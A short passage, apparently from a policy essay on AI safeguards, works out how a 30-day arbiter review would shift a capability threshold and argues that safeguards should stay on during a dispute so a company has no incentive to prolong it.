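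The arbiter would also take time to decide. At one doubling every four months, a 30-day review adds about a quarter of a doubling to the margin, which would lower the starting point in the worked example from 4 hours to about 3.4. A second opinion is worth that small reduction, as long as the safeguards stay on until the arbiter decides. If the company can release the model without them in the meantime, it has a reason to prolong the dispute.
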